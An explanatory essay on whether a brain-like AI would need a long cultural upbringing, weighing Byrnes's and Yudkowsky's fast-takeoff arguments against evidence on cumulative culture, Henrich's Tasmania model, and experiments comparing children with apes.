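# Culture and upbringing as inputs to human intelligence, and whether a brain-like AI would need them

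## The argument that a brain-like algorithm would still need an upbringing

A newborn can do very little, but twenty years later the same person can hold down a job, follow an argument and learn a new trade from a book. This is partly because the brain learns well and partly because of the person's *upbringing*, meaning the years of care, play, practice and teaching between birth and adult competence, most of them spent among people who already know a great deal. Researchers in artificial intelligence disagree about how much each contributes, and the answer affects what to expect if somebody works out how the brain learns and writes it down as a program. A very capable machine could follow soon after if the brain's way of learning contributes most, but if the upbringing does, the program would be closer to a newborn.

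A *learning algorithm* is the procedure by which a brain or program changes itself in response to experience, as distinct from what it has learned. Nobody has built a *brain-like algorithm*, a program that would learn by the same principles as the human brain and start without acquired knowledge.

### The efficiency argument

A human brain runs on about 20 watts and reaches adult competence within one lifetime, so an algorithm as good as the brain's should be cheap to train. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes estimated the cost in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021). He assumed, for the sake of argument, that human intelligence has a "secret sauce", that this is a learning algorithm very unlike today's neural networks, and that people will eventually find and understand it. On those assumptions, he thought it plausible, meaning a probability above roughly 25 percent,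 that training a world-changing AI from scratch would cost less than $10 million.

Byrnes estimated that simulating a brain in real time on computer chips would take about 200 kilowatts, ten thousand times the 20 watts a real brain uses, though he later marked the chip-efficiency figure behind that estimate as doubtful. If the estimate is right, the electricity would cost about $20 an hour, or a little over $5 million for thirty years. He also expected engineers to find much more efficient methods than simulation once they understood what the neurons were computing. For example, some circuits of perhaps thirty neurons only send a wave of activity round and round, and a programmer who knows that can replace all thirty with one line of code for a sine wave.

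Plenty of rich companies could already have paid for such a cheap training run, but none has done it. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose draft report on AI timelines Byrnes was answering, counted this as a major point against the idea. Byrnes replied that companies cannot pay to run an algorithm that nobody has discovered. This is also why the change could be sudden. Chips, money and trained engineers accumulate while only the algorithm is missing (he calls this a hardware overhang), so everything else is already in place when someone discovers it.

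He took this argument further in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He argued that the brain's algorithm must be simple enough to fit in a rather small genome, and that the same design took people from the African savannah to farming, computers and rockets. Eight billion people now have it, and they can take up work such as industrial design without a redesigned brain. He contrasts this kind of learner with *large language models* (LLMs), AI systems that developers first train to predict human-written text and then train further on tasks. In his view, LLMs get nearly all their power from imitating that text, while a brain-like AI would work things out for itself. He guesses that a brain-like approach would go from seeming irrelevant to outthinking people in essentially every field in two years at most, and possibly in no time at all.

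### What goes into a competent adult

The argument so far describes the learner and the resources it runs on, but leaves out what it learns from. Each of those eight billion copies that learned to do industrial design first grew up among people who talked to it, then had some schooling, and then joined a trade with drawings, standards and colleagues. François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made this objection in his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*: "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape." Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of the idea that AI could improve very fast, quoted the essay at length and answered it in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

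Byrnes's account of the brain makes the objection harder to dismiss. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, he proposes that more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume, including the whole cortex, starts out useless, with first signals that help the animal no more often than chance would. He compares it to an empty flash drive, which has nothing to read until something is written to it. The genome still supplies the rules for changing connections, the rules for turning what has been learned into action, the large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each region learns and at what age, so his proposal differs from the old idea of the blank slate. The brainstem and hypothalamus, on his account, also work from birth. But if he is right, nearly everything an adult knows was learned, and it is fair to ask where that knowledge came from.

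It helps to separate four inputs:

- **The genome**, which builds the body and the learning algorithm, along with some innate drives and reflexes.
- **The person's own experience**, such as falling over, handling objects and finding out what works.
- **What other people pass on**, which includes language, facts, skills and ways of doing things. Much of this is *cumulative culture*, improved over generations until it holds more than one person could invent in a lifetime.
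- **The tools and institutions the person keeps using**, from pencils to libraries to employers.

An adult dividing 7,896 by 24 on paper sees that 24 goes into 78 three times, writes 3, subtracts 72 and has 6 left. She brings down the 9 to make 69, writes 2, subtracts 48 and has 21 left. She brings down the 6 to make 216, which is exactly nine times 24, so the answer is 329. Because she writes down the 6 and the 21, she doesn't have to remember them. She inherited eyes, hands and a brain able to learn the routine through her genome. She learned to control the pencil and work quickly through her own experience, which included getting a few hundred sums wrong. Other people taught her the numerals, the multiplication table, the convention that a digit's position sets its value, and the routine itself. She probably would not have invented any of these herself.

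The four categories fit this example, but they overlap. She did the practice herself, but a teacher chose the sums, and the numerals are both something she learned and a tool she still uses. The example also shows that losing different inputs has different effects. Without the paper she would be slower and make mistakes, while without the teaching she would have no method at all. The effects would differ again for a computer, because it has enough working memory to do without paper and a programmer can write the routine in an afternoon. But nobody has a short recipe for recognizing that a problem about sharing out wages calls for division.

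The contributions of experience and teaching can also be hard to tell apart from the genome's. Byrnes imagines a bird born able to judge a good song but not to sing one. No other bird teaches it, but it learns to sing by trial and error, guided by its innate sense of what sounds good. An ability can therefore take a long time to develop even when little information comes from outside.

### The argument in four steps

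With the inputs separated, the case against a sudden arrival looks like this:

1. An adult's general competence depends on culture and a long upbringing.
2. Culture and upbringing supply content, and not only a trigger.
3. Nobody can give a machine that content both cheaply and quickly.
4. So finding the brain's learning algorithm would not quickly yield capable agents.

People mean different things by competence, so the first step is less obvious than it sounds. The forum essay *On the Shoulders of Giants* makes the strong claim that without accumulated cultural knowledge humans are no different from other apes. Another forum post, *How Smart Are Humans?*, questions whether humans are much smarter than animals. This matters because the size of that gap is a standard reason for expecting machines to pull ahead of humans in turn. Byrnes would say that both focus on the wrong thing. He uses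 "general intelligence" to mean the ability to figure out what one doesn't already know. A machine with that ability that had never come across cryptocurrency could spend a day reading about it and experimenting with the code, and become an expert.

That reply works well for stored facts but less well for the skills that figuring things out relies on. The machine in his example reads, which is a skill people teach, as are arithmetic, taking notes, and checking a claim against a second source. If a large part of the ability to figure things out is itself a product of culture, he can't separate knowledge from the ability to acquire it as clearly as he needs to. Judging how large that part is requires evidence about apes, children and schools.

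The second step depends on distinguishing two kinds of input that development may need. A *trigger*, such as light for vision, is necessary but carries little of the information in the resulting ability. *Content*, such as algebra lessons, carries the knowledge itself. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky uses the visual cortex to show how easily the two are confused. The visual cortex develops badly without visual input, but this does not mean that the brain absorbs the knowledge of how to see from the environment. Light was always present as the species evolved, so genetically guided development could come to depend on it. He thinks that if one childhood in ten had passed in total darkness, the visual cortex would very likely have evolved to develop without light, perhaps with the retina sending the brain simple made-up shapes to practise on.

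Human company was always there too. If a child deprived of it fails to develop normally, that alone doesn't show whether the company was a trigger or content, because removing either does damage. A better test is whether the result varies with the input. Children who grow up in different kinds of daylight end up with much the same vision, but children speak whichever language they grow up hearing, such as French or Korean. Vocabulary and long division are plainly content by this test. It is much less clear whether the more basic habits of controlled, deliberate thought are. Yudkowsky adds that even if children do pick up those habits from other people, this would not show that there was too much to store in genes, because evolution never had to store them there.

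The argument depends mostly on its third step. *On the Shoulders of Giants* supports this step by arguing that the more general a learning system is, the less knowledge its builders can put in by hand. Even with a working artificial brain, nobody would know which connections to set to make it play chess, and teaching it would be far easier. The essay therefore concludes that the first highly intelligent systems will be those that can take in human knowledge, and that they will need some inborn tendency to pay attention to people, since an infant who cared as much about background noise as about its mother's voice would probably never learn to talk. It grants that a sufficiently intelligent system might make sense of the world without help, but holds that such a system would have to be far more intelligent than a human.

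The teaching could still be fast. Yudkowsky points out that every person has to learn from scratch because nobody can copy knowledge between brains. Software can be copied, so a long machine upbringing might have to happen only once. He also argues that the lack of an evolved shortcut doesn't show that engineers can't design one, since people build cars even though natural selection never gave an animal wheels. Byrnes considers the case that would favor the third step most, in which a machine can learn only by controlling a physical robot, handling objects and chatting with people for tens of thousands of hours, one after another. Even infinitely fast computers would not shorten that process. He thinks this case is highly unlikely, and expects most of the training to come from videos, books and virtual environments, with a little real-world practice at the end. He later forecast that going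 from a random start to adult human level would take perhaps a couple of weeks.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

People who argue about this often defend different claims. The weak claim is that a brain-like machine would need some upbringing, and the strong one is that this upbringing would put years between finding the algorithm and having a capable agent.

The weak conclusion follows from the first two steps, and hardly anyone disputes it. One reader of *On the Shoulders of Giants* complained that an AI's need to take in human knowledge was "trivially true", since that is more or less what machine learning is for. Yudkowsky also concedes, as a matter of mathematics, that getting from a broad ability to learn to a solution of a particular problem takes some amount of experience. But he objects that this does not show that the amount is large, or that acquiring it takes three decades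 rather than three days.

He is right about the logic, but showing that a delay has not been proved does not show that it would be short. The length of any delay would depend on how much content there is, how fast a machine could take it in, whether someone has already written it down in a usable form, and how many attempts it would take before the process worked.

### Turing's child machine

Turing (1950) introduced the imitation game, a test in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by their typed answers, and asked how anyone could write a program to play it. He guessed that about a billion binary digits of storage would be enough to play the game well. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people might finish in fifty years if they discarded nothing, so he wanted a faster method.

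Turing suggested building a child's mind instead of an adult's, and then educating it. He divided an adult mind into its initial state at birth, the education it has received, and other experience. The first is close to the genome's contribution, and the other two roughly match teaching and personal experience, though talk that a child overhears would count as "other experience" even though it comes from other people. His scheme leaves out tools and institutions. He hoped that the child brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that programming it would be easy. Educating it would, as a first approximation, take about as much work as educating a human child.

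Turing believed in both a simple algorithm and a laborious upbringing. On the same pages he noted that the parts of existing machines that corresponded to nerve cells already ran about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. He treated this as a margin of safety and did not use it to shorten the schooling. He probably had a human teacher in mind, who would still talk at human speed.

Turing recognized that the channel between teacher and pupil mattered. A pupil that learns only from rewards and punishments can receive roughly no more information than the number of rewards and punishments it gets. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" this way, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take a great many blows. The machine would therefore need a language for instructions. It could do without legs and perhaps without eyes, since Helen Keller's case showed that education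 works as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions somehow. Two years earlier, in *Intelligent Machinery* (1948), he had held that human intelligence realizes its potential only with suitable education, and had suggested that the infant cortex is an "unorganized machine" that education organizes. He also taught a simple child machine a few things, but admitted that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as much of a success.

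Turing also expected the first child machine to be a poor one. The experimenter would have to teach it, see how well it learned, alter the design and teach the next. If each round takes twenty years, the upbringing slows the discovery of the algorithm as well as what comes after it, which weakens the efficiency argument more than the four steps above suggest. Byrnes answers that researchers would experiment on small versions, and that as few as one or two full-length upbringings might be enough. He points to GPT-3, an LLM from 2020, which he believes had only one full training run, with the settings worked out beforehand on smaller models. It is hard to know whether small versions of a brain-like learner would be as informative, since some faults of an upbringing might show only late in it.

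Byrnes, who added to his 2025 post in July 2026, is the most explicit defender of the fast side today, and Yudkowsky's 2017 reply is that side's fullest answer to the argument from upbringing. Chollet's 2017 essay is the clearest statement of the slow side. *On the Shoulders of Giants* also holds that intelligence depends on culture, but takes no position on how long a machine would need to absorb it.

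## Knowledge that builds up over generations

Most of the evidence on whether adult competence depends on culture comes from research into why humans can do so much more than other apes. One common answer is that humans build on what earlier generations worked out.

Many animals learn from each other, but that alone doesn't let a species build up much knowledge. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) describes the case of Imo, a young Japanese macaque who in 1953 began dipping sweet potatoes in a stream to get the sand off. Within ten years macaques were washing potatoes in the sea between bites, perhaps for the flavor. The habit had spread and changed, but one bright macaque could probably have come up with both versions, whereas no person starting from nothing could discover how to split the atom in a single lifetime.

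Researchers disagree about whether Imo's troop of macaques had cumulative culture. *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* (Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues, 2020) traces the disagreement to two definitions. Some researchers use a process definition, which counts any habit that improves as animals copy and modify it, while others use a product definition, which counts only what no individual could invent alone. The macaques meet the first definition but probably not the second. The argument about upbringing depends on the product definition, because if one person could reinvent everything in a culture, a machine as able as that person could do the same and would have little need for teachers.

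### Explorers who starved

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the best-known case for cumulative culture in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He thinks our species owes its success much more to a shared stock of know-how than to individual brainpower. As a test, he looks at how European explorers, who were capable adults, coped when they were stranded without the local know-how.

Sir John Franklin's expedition left England in 1845 to find the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped its two ships near King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, and in April 1848 the 105 surviving men abandoned them and set off on foot. None of the men got home. The Netsilik Inuit lived and raised children in the same region without naval supplies.

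To eat there in winter, a hunter has to find the small breathing hole that a seal keeps open in the snow-covered sea ice. He stands over it, sometimes for hours, and strikes with a harpoon whose head comes off inside the seal and stays tied to a line. The blubber fuels a stone lamp, which melts ice for drinking water and warms a snow house. He can only stand still for that long in well-made fur clothing, so a clever sailor who worked out the harpoon would still have frozen while he waited unless someone knew how to cut and sew the furs.

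Roald Amundsen spent two winters on King William Island, starting in 1903, and survived. He had no more natural ability than Franklin's officers, but the Netsilik taught him about clothing and sleds, and he was willing to learn from them.

The forum essay *Limits to Learning*, which applies Henrich's ideas to AI, also cites Arctic explorers, and concludes that the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees is "small to none". The explorers' example can't support that conclusion. Franklin's men were a large party in country that fed small, scattered groups, and many were probably ill before they left the ships. They failed at a very hard task, inventing a whole way of life within months while starving. They had also grown up in a culture, so their fate doesn't show how an untaught human would compare with an ape.

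The case shows that intelligence and good equipment are a poor substitute for local knowledge. But Amundsen's success complicates the expectation that a brain-like AI would acquire such knowledge slowly. In two winters, he learned enough of what the ancestors of the Netsilik took many generations to develop. Knowledge that is very slow to discover can be fairly quick to pass on, at least to someone who already knows how to learn from other people.

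### What children and other animals pick up from each other

If cumulative culture explains the gap between humans and other apes, other apes must lack something it requires. In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012) looked for it using a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the one before. Pushing a door aside released a poor reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to release a better one, and turning a dial let it slide further still to release the best. The rewards were carrot, apple and grapes for chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys, and stickers of increasing size for children aged three and four.

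Fifteen of the 35 children, who were tested in eight groups, reached the last stage within two and a half hours. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached it in 30 hours, and no capuchin did in 53 hours. The researchers also trained one chimpanzee in each of four other groups to operate the whole box, but this helped her companions very little.

The children worked on the box together. Dean and colleagues counted 23 occasions on which one child told another what to do ("push that button there") and 215 on which a child gave away a sticker. They saw no teaching of this kind and no voluntary gifts among the chimpanzees or capuchins. All 15 children who reached the last stage had copied others, been taught or received gifts, while most of the children who made no progress had no such help. Dean and colleagues concluded that teaching, imitation and generosity were responsible for the children's success.

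They hadn't tested children on their own. Reindl and colleagues did, giving 35 children of about the same age up to 20 minutes each with the same box. Nine solved all three stages, compared with 15 of the 35 children in groups, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Children in groups were much more likely to get started, with 27 solving at least one stage compared with 16 of those who worked alone. So company helped, perhaps mostly by making children keen to try, but a four-year-old could find the solution alone, which means the puzzle box didn't test cumulative culture on the product definition.

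The comparison between species also has a weakness, which the primatologist Victoria Horner raised in National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*. The chimpanzees worked for food and the children for stickers, and the children might have been less easy-going about candy. She agreed that humans are much better at cumulative culture, but didn't think the data showed that chimpanzees have none.

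Two experiments published in March 2024 tested a narrower idea, that only humans can learn from others what they could not have invented themselves. In one, Bridges and colleagues built a box in which a bumblebee had to push a blue tab out of the way, for no reward, before it could push a red tab to reach sugar water. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 or 72 hours in total, and no bee opened one. The researchers could train demonstrator bees only by putting a reward under the blue tab and gradually taking it away. They then paired 15 untrained bees with these demonstrators, and five learned to open the box without getting a reward for the blue tab.

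All five had followed demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one movement. Bees that followed demonstrators with a two-push technique learned nothing. Bridges and colleagues suspect that the learners followed so closely that they squeezed through too, without needing anything as sophisticated as imitation. They also admit that one bee in a million might solve the box alone.

van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, did something similar with 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a spring-loaded drawer, hold it open, put the ball in and let the drawer close, and a few peanuts would follow. For three months nobody managed it, although there were about 75 balls lying around and the animals wanted the peanuts enough to break the lid off. The researchers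 then trained one female in each of the two groups. Over the next two months 14 others learned the trick, each after being close by for at least nine successes.

The results of the ball-and-drawer task count against some researchers' view that apes only reinvent habits each could have come up with alone, and that their apparent traditions are many separate inventions. But van Leeuwen and colleagues can't say whether the chimpanzees copied the technique or only learned which objects mattered. Their estimate of how much of the learning was social is also imprecise, ranging from 18.5 to 100 percent of cases.

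These results make it hard to argue that only humans can learn what they couldn't invent themselves. But they don't show cumulative culture in bees or chimpanzees, because humans designed the solutions and trained the first demonstrators, and no animal then improved on what it had learned. Field studies offer better candidates for cumulative culture. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes Christophe Boesch's argument, based on more than 30 years of studies in the wild, that local methods of nut-cracking and honey extraction look like additions to older techniques. Nobody saw the additions happen, so their history is inferred. The difference between humans and other animals now seems to be one of degree, though it is enormous.

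### How many people it takes to keep a skill

A culture can also lose what it has built up. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, proposed an explanation for one such case. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By the time Europeans arrived, he writes, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal people across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. At one site there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, and one for every 15 about 3,000 years later. Bone tools disappear from the record soon after.

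Henrich's model involves N people who practise the same skill, such as making nets. Each has a skill score, *z*. In the next generation everybody tries to copy the best net-maker, and most of them do it a little worse, while a few do it better through luck or experiment. The average skill then changes by

Δz̄ = −α + β(ε + ln N)

where

- **Δz̄** is the change in average skill from one generation to the next;
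- **α** is how far the typical copier falls short of the person copied, which is large when a skill is hard to learn by watching;
- **β** is how much copiers differ from one another in what they end up doing;
- **N** is the number of people who learn from each other;
- **ε** is Euler's constant, about 0.577, and **ln** is the natural logarithm.

Henrich derives the formula by assuming that copying errors give the copiers' scores a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided hump with a long tail on the high side. The distribution peaks α below the best person's score, and the new generation's average is βε above that peak. In a group of N people whose scores follow this distribution, the best person scores on average β ln N above the group's mean. The average therefore changes by −α + βε + β ln N from one generation to the next, which is the formula above.

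The skill holds steady when Δz̄ is zero. That happens when ln N = α/β − ε, or

N = e^(α/β − ε)

If α is seven times β, the threshold group size is N = e^6.423, or about 620 people. A larger group keeps improving, while a smaller one gets worse with each generation. Harder skills need many more people, because each increase of 1 in α/β multiplies the threshold by about 2.7. At α/β = 8, it is about 1,670 people.

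Henrich put the Tasmanian population at 4,000 when Europeans arrived. He reduced this to an N of about 800 by leaving out children, one sex (since men and women did different work) and older people unlikely to take up anything new. In a group that size, a skill with α/β = 7 would go on improving while one with α/β = 8 would decay. Henrich thinks the record fits this pattern, since Tasmanian stone tools got slightly finer while more complicated things vanished. His example of a complicated skill is making a bone-tipped arrow in Tierra del Fuego, which took 14 steps, seven tools and four kinds of wood, and which small errors could ruin. He contrasts this with the way Tasmanian women dived for crustaceans in cold water, which took strength and a great deal of practice but probably benefited less from watching an expert.

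Other archaeologists doubt that the Tasmanians lost skills they needed. Some argue that grease and ocher kept people warm enough, or that giving up fish made sense when there were seals to eat. One suggests that they never fished, and that the fish bones came from seals' stomachs. Henrich replies that the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived on similar foods in a colder climate, kept their nets, barbed spears, bone tools and sewn clothes. There were at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians, and the Fuegians stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

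The number 620 deserves little weight, because nobody has measured α or β for real crafts. The answer also depends heavily on the long tail of the Gumbel distribution, which makes it fairly likely that somebody will greatly outdo the teacher. If the copiers' scores followed an ordinary bell curve with the same average and spread, the same skill would need about two million learners. Larger groups would still do better, but nobody could use the model to work out which real groups were too small. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population matters much less in models that use Herbert Simon's definition of complexity, which concerns how the parts of a thing depend on each other.

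Krist Vaesen and the anthropologist Mark Collard have both argued, on archaeological grounds, that the evidence doesn't fit the population-size hypothesis. *Expanding the causal menu* quotes a tally by Collard and colleagues in which more than two-thirds of the tests of the hypothesis failed to support it. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicts the complexity of a group's tools better than population density does. People who might starve if a hunt fails have good reason to make better weapons.

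Defenders of the model answer that most of these tests count the wrong people. N is the number of people who learn from one another, so a small band that trades and marries widely may belong to a very large pool, and counting only the band can understate N. This is reasonable, and Henrich made the same point in 2004, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test because contact between ancient bands leaves few traces. Some evidence supports the model. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found that, among 40 farming and herding peoples, larger populations had more tools and more complex ones. The review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reports that in laboratory experiments, improvements build up more readily in larger or partially connected groups.

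Population size probably matters in some settings and not in others. The first step of the argument doesn't depend on it, because people could rely on inherited skills whatever preserves them. In the model's terms, Yudkowsky's point about copying software means α is zero and no skill decays. But β is zero too, so the copies improve only if something makes them try different things.

### Copying and reasoning

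In Henrich's model, a craft can improve without anyone understanding it, as long as people copy whoever does best. His real-world example is manioc, a root that in many varieties contains compounds that release cyanide. People who follow a long procedure to make it safe often can't explain what the steps are for.

A team in Lille tested the idea with a four-spoked wheel that rolled down a one-meter track. Each spoke had a weight that could slide in or out. Weights close to the axle make the wheel easier to spin, and a lopsided arrangement can give it a better start. Students worked in chains of five. Each student chose five settings on a computer, one at a time, and saw the previous student's last two settings and the wheel speeds they produced. The students then answered ten questions about which of two wheels would be faster.

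Over 14 chains, the average speed on the last attempt rose from about 124 meters an hour for the first person to 146 for the fifth, when the maximum possible was about 154. The average test score went from 4.6 out of ten to 4.5. In another 14 chains, people could also pass on a written theory, and their wheels got faster at much the same rate. Most theories covered at most one of the two principles. People who inherited a theory about balance, for example, understood balance better and the other principle worse, apparently because they stopped trying settings that the theory didn't mention.

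Later versions of the experiment weaken what looks like strong support for improvement without understanding. A team in Lyon that included the psychologist François Osiurak repeated much of the original experiment and concluded that reasoning about the wheel did matter. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third version, run in Gothenburg with 90 people. Participants' written theories improved over the first four generations, and better theories went with faster wheels. Scores on the ten-question test were related to neither. Högberg and colleagues argue that the test was badly matched to the task, because participants had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing finished ones.

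If they are right, the flat scores in Lille don't show that nobody learned anything. The students there also tended to try sensible settings from the start rather than choosing at random. The experiment would then support a more modest conclusion, that people can get close to the best design with a partial and sometimes mistaken understanding of why it works.

Understanding may also matter more when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* counters the manioc example by arguing that someone who has only learned the steps is stuck when the usual materials run out, while someone who knows what each step is for can look for a substitute. People who have to make something from scratch also seem to use reasoning to work out how. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* describes a basket-making experiment in which people who worked alone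 still improved their designs from one attempt to the next.

Osiurak and his colleague Emanuelle Reynaud build a rival account on this. They think cumulative technology depends on *technical reasoning*, a mostly wordless ability to work out how physical objects will behave and to apply what was learned in one situation to another. People need it both to improve a tool and to understand one they are given. The psychologist Steven Pinker gives individual thought an even larger role. In his account, humans live by figuring out how plants, animals and materials work and turning this into traps, tools and plans, and language and cooperation let them share the results. He thinks there would be little worth copying if individuals had no ideas of their own, but he doesn't deny that culture matters, because he holds that these abilities evolved together and made each other more useful.

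All these researchers accept the first step of the argument in the sense that a modern adult relies on knowledge no individual could have discovered. They differ over how much of the ability to figure things out also comes from culture. If Pinker is right, most of that ability comes from the genome, and a brain-like machine would start out ignorant but well able to catch up, much as Byrnes expects. On Osiurak and Reynaud's view, the machine would need plenty of practice with physical objects, real or simulated, and could get some of it without a teacher.

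Henrich's view is the least favorable to a machine that develops without culture, but part of it supports such a machine's prospects. He argues that culture and genes shaped each other. Once there was useful know-how to learn, natural selection favored bigger brains, longer childhoods and a strong urge to copy skilled people, which in turn let more know-how accumulate. If he is right, some of what culture did for humans is already part of the brain's learning algorithm, and a program built on the same principles would have it from the start.

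The wheel experiments can't show how much that is. The participants were all adults, nearly all of them university students, and had about twenty years of upbringing, so even those who reasoned alone may have been using habits of thought that other people had taught them. Comparisons of toddlers with apes come closer to separating the two.

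## Whether humans differ from apes in general intelligence or in learning from others

Toddlers have had only a couple of years to learn from other people, so comparing them with apes gives some idea of what humans bring to their upbringing. Psychologists have two main explanations for the difference between human and ape intelligence. The simpler one is that humans have more *general intelligence*, because a brain three times the size of an ape's remembers more, learns faster and draws better inferences about everything. The other, the *cultural intelligence hypothesis*, is that humans differ from other apes mainly in early-developing skills for learning from and with others. If it is right, a toddler understands cups, sticks and quantities about as well as a chimpanzee does but is much better at learning what the people nearby know, and most adult abilities develop from that learning. The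 psychologist Michael Tomasello, who helped develop the hypothesis, also includes motives, such as children's desire to look at things with someone, share goals and tell people what they have noticed.

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, defend a modern version of the general view. They think humans evolved a greater capacity to store information and pass it between systems such as memory, attention and learning, probably through more densely packed neurons in the cortex. An increase in capacity can produce a difference in kind. For example, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, an animal has to hold at least four items in memory to recognize the repeating sequence ABAB, so one that can hold only three will never recognize it. Cantlon and Piantadosi similarly attribute the animals' failures at the last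 stage of the three-stage puzzle box to the amount of information that stage required.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about very young children. If the cultural explanation is right, then at some age before reading, number symbols and school have had much effect, children should do no better than apes with physical objects but much better at dealing with people. If humans simply have more general intelligence, children should be ahead by about the same amount in both. Cantlon and Piantadosi's version of this second explanation would allow some unevenness, since an easy test wouldn't strain the capacity of either children or apes.

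### The ape and toddler test battery

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested these predictions on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children. The chimpanzees lived in sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, the orangutans in a care center in Indonesia, and the children in a German city. The children were all within two months of two and a half years old. The chimpanzees were 3 to 21 years old, averaging ten, and the orangutans averaged six. Each participant did 16 tasks that were new to them, which took three to five hours over several days.

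Ten of the tasks were physical. In some, the experimenter hid a reward under one of three cups, then swapped the cups or turned the tray, and the participant had to find it. Others involved choosing the larger of two amounts, finding a reward by the sound it made when the experimenter shook the cups, or using a stick to pull in something out of reach. In the six social tasks, the participant had to use what another person did. The experimenter might show how to get a reward out of a tube, point at the cup that hid it, or try and fail to open one of two cups, and the participant had to work out which one she wanted.

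The table gives the percentage of correct responses that Herrmann and colleagues recorded.

| Scale | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All physical tasks** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Social learning (copying a solution) | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind (working out what others see and want) | 65 | 40 | 36 |
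| **All social tasks** | **74** | **36** | **33** |

Children and chimpanzees scored the same on the physical tasks, but children scored about twice as high as chimpanzees or orangutans on the social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues took this as strong support for the cultural intelligence hypothesis and no support for the general intelligence hypothesis.

The tie on causality depends on the stick task, a single trial in which 74 percent of the chimpanzees but only 23 percent of the children got the reward. The children did better on the other three causal tasks. Without the stick task, they would have averaged about 80 percent and the chimpanzees 63 percent. Herrmann and colleagues noticed this pattern and acknowledged that humans might be set apart by a grasp of hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions.

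Guessing also hides differences in skill on the physical tasks. A participant who didn't know which of two cups had rattled would still be right half the time. Participants could succeed by guessing in 90 percent of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones. About two-thirds of the children's lead over the chimpanzees on the social tasks comes from the social learning scale, which had only three trials.

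### How the gap changes between two and four

At two and a half, the children had been talking for about a year but were several years from reading and school. An older group might have done better on the physical tasks because adults had taught them to count. Culture also affects how people deal with space. Herrmann and colleagues mention a study in which young children preferred to orient themselves in much the same way as apes do, while older children preferred the way that was usual in their own culture. Ten-year-olds would presumably have beaten the chimpanzees on nearly every task, and it would have been impossible to tell whether the cause was better brains or more teaching.

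In *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes*, Wobber, Herrmann and colleagues (2014) gave 14 similar tasks to 48 children and 49 chimpanzees and bonobos, all aged about two, three or four. At two, the children were ahead of the apes on the social tasks but level with them on the physical ones. By four, the children were well ahead on both, while four-year-old apes did no better than two-year-old apes. The children and apes scored about the same on three further tasks that measured attention and motivation, so the children weren't simply more motivated. The researchers also followed 44 young apes for three years and found further support for this pattern.

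The cultural intelligence hypothesis predicts this, since children develop social skills first and then use them to learn about everything else. But a more powerful brain that takes longer to mature could produce the same result without culture. Two-year-olds might do no better than apes on physical tasks only because their brains have more developing to do. Researchers would need to test four-year-olds whom nobody had talked to or taught to separate these explanations. Raising a child that way would be unethical, though some children have suffered comparable neglect.

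### Human testers and unequal upbringings

Several primatologists thought the 2007 comparison was unfair to the apes. In the letter *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, de Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008) pointed out that the social tasks depended on the relationship with the experimenter, who was human. The children also heard spoken instructions and sat with a parent, who might have given unintended hints, while the apes were alone behind a barrier. Other experiments had shown that chimpanzees can learn techniques from familiar chimpanzees and pass them on accurately.

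In a reply printed with the letter, Herrmann and colleagues argued that most of these handicaps would also have affected the physical tasks, where the chimpanzees did as well as the children. Of the handicaps, only the experimenter's species could explain a gap confined to the social tasks. But where possible, the researchers had chosen social tasks on which apes were known to do about as well with humans as with other apes. The children had also been shyer of new people and objects than the apes were, and the one earlier study that directly compared human and ape demonstrators had found no difference.

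They also clarified that apes do learn by watching, but often prefer to solve a problem in their own way, while children more often follow the demonstrator's exact method. So the difference in copying, the largest in the battery, may partly reflect preference rather than ability.

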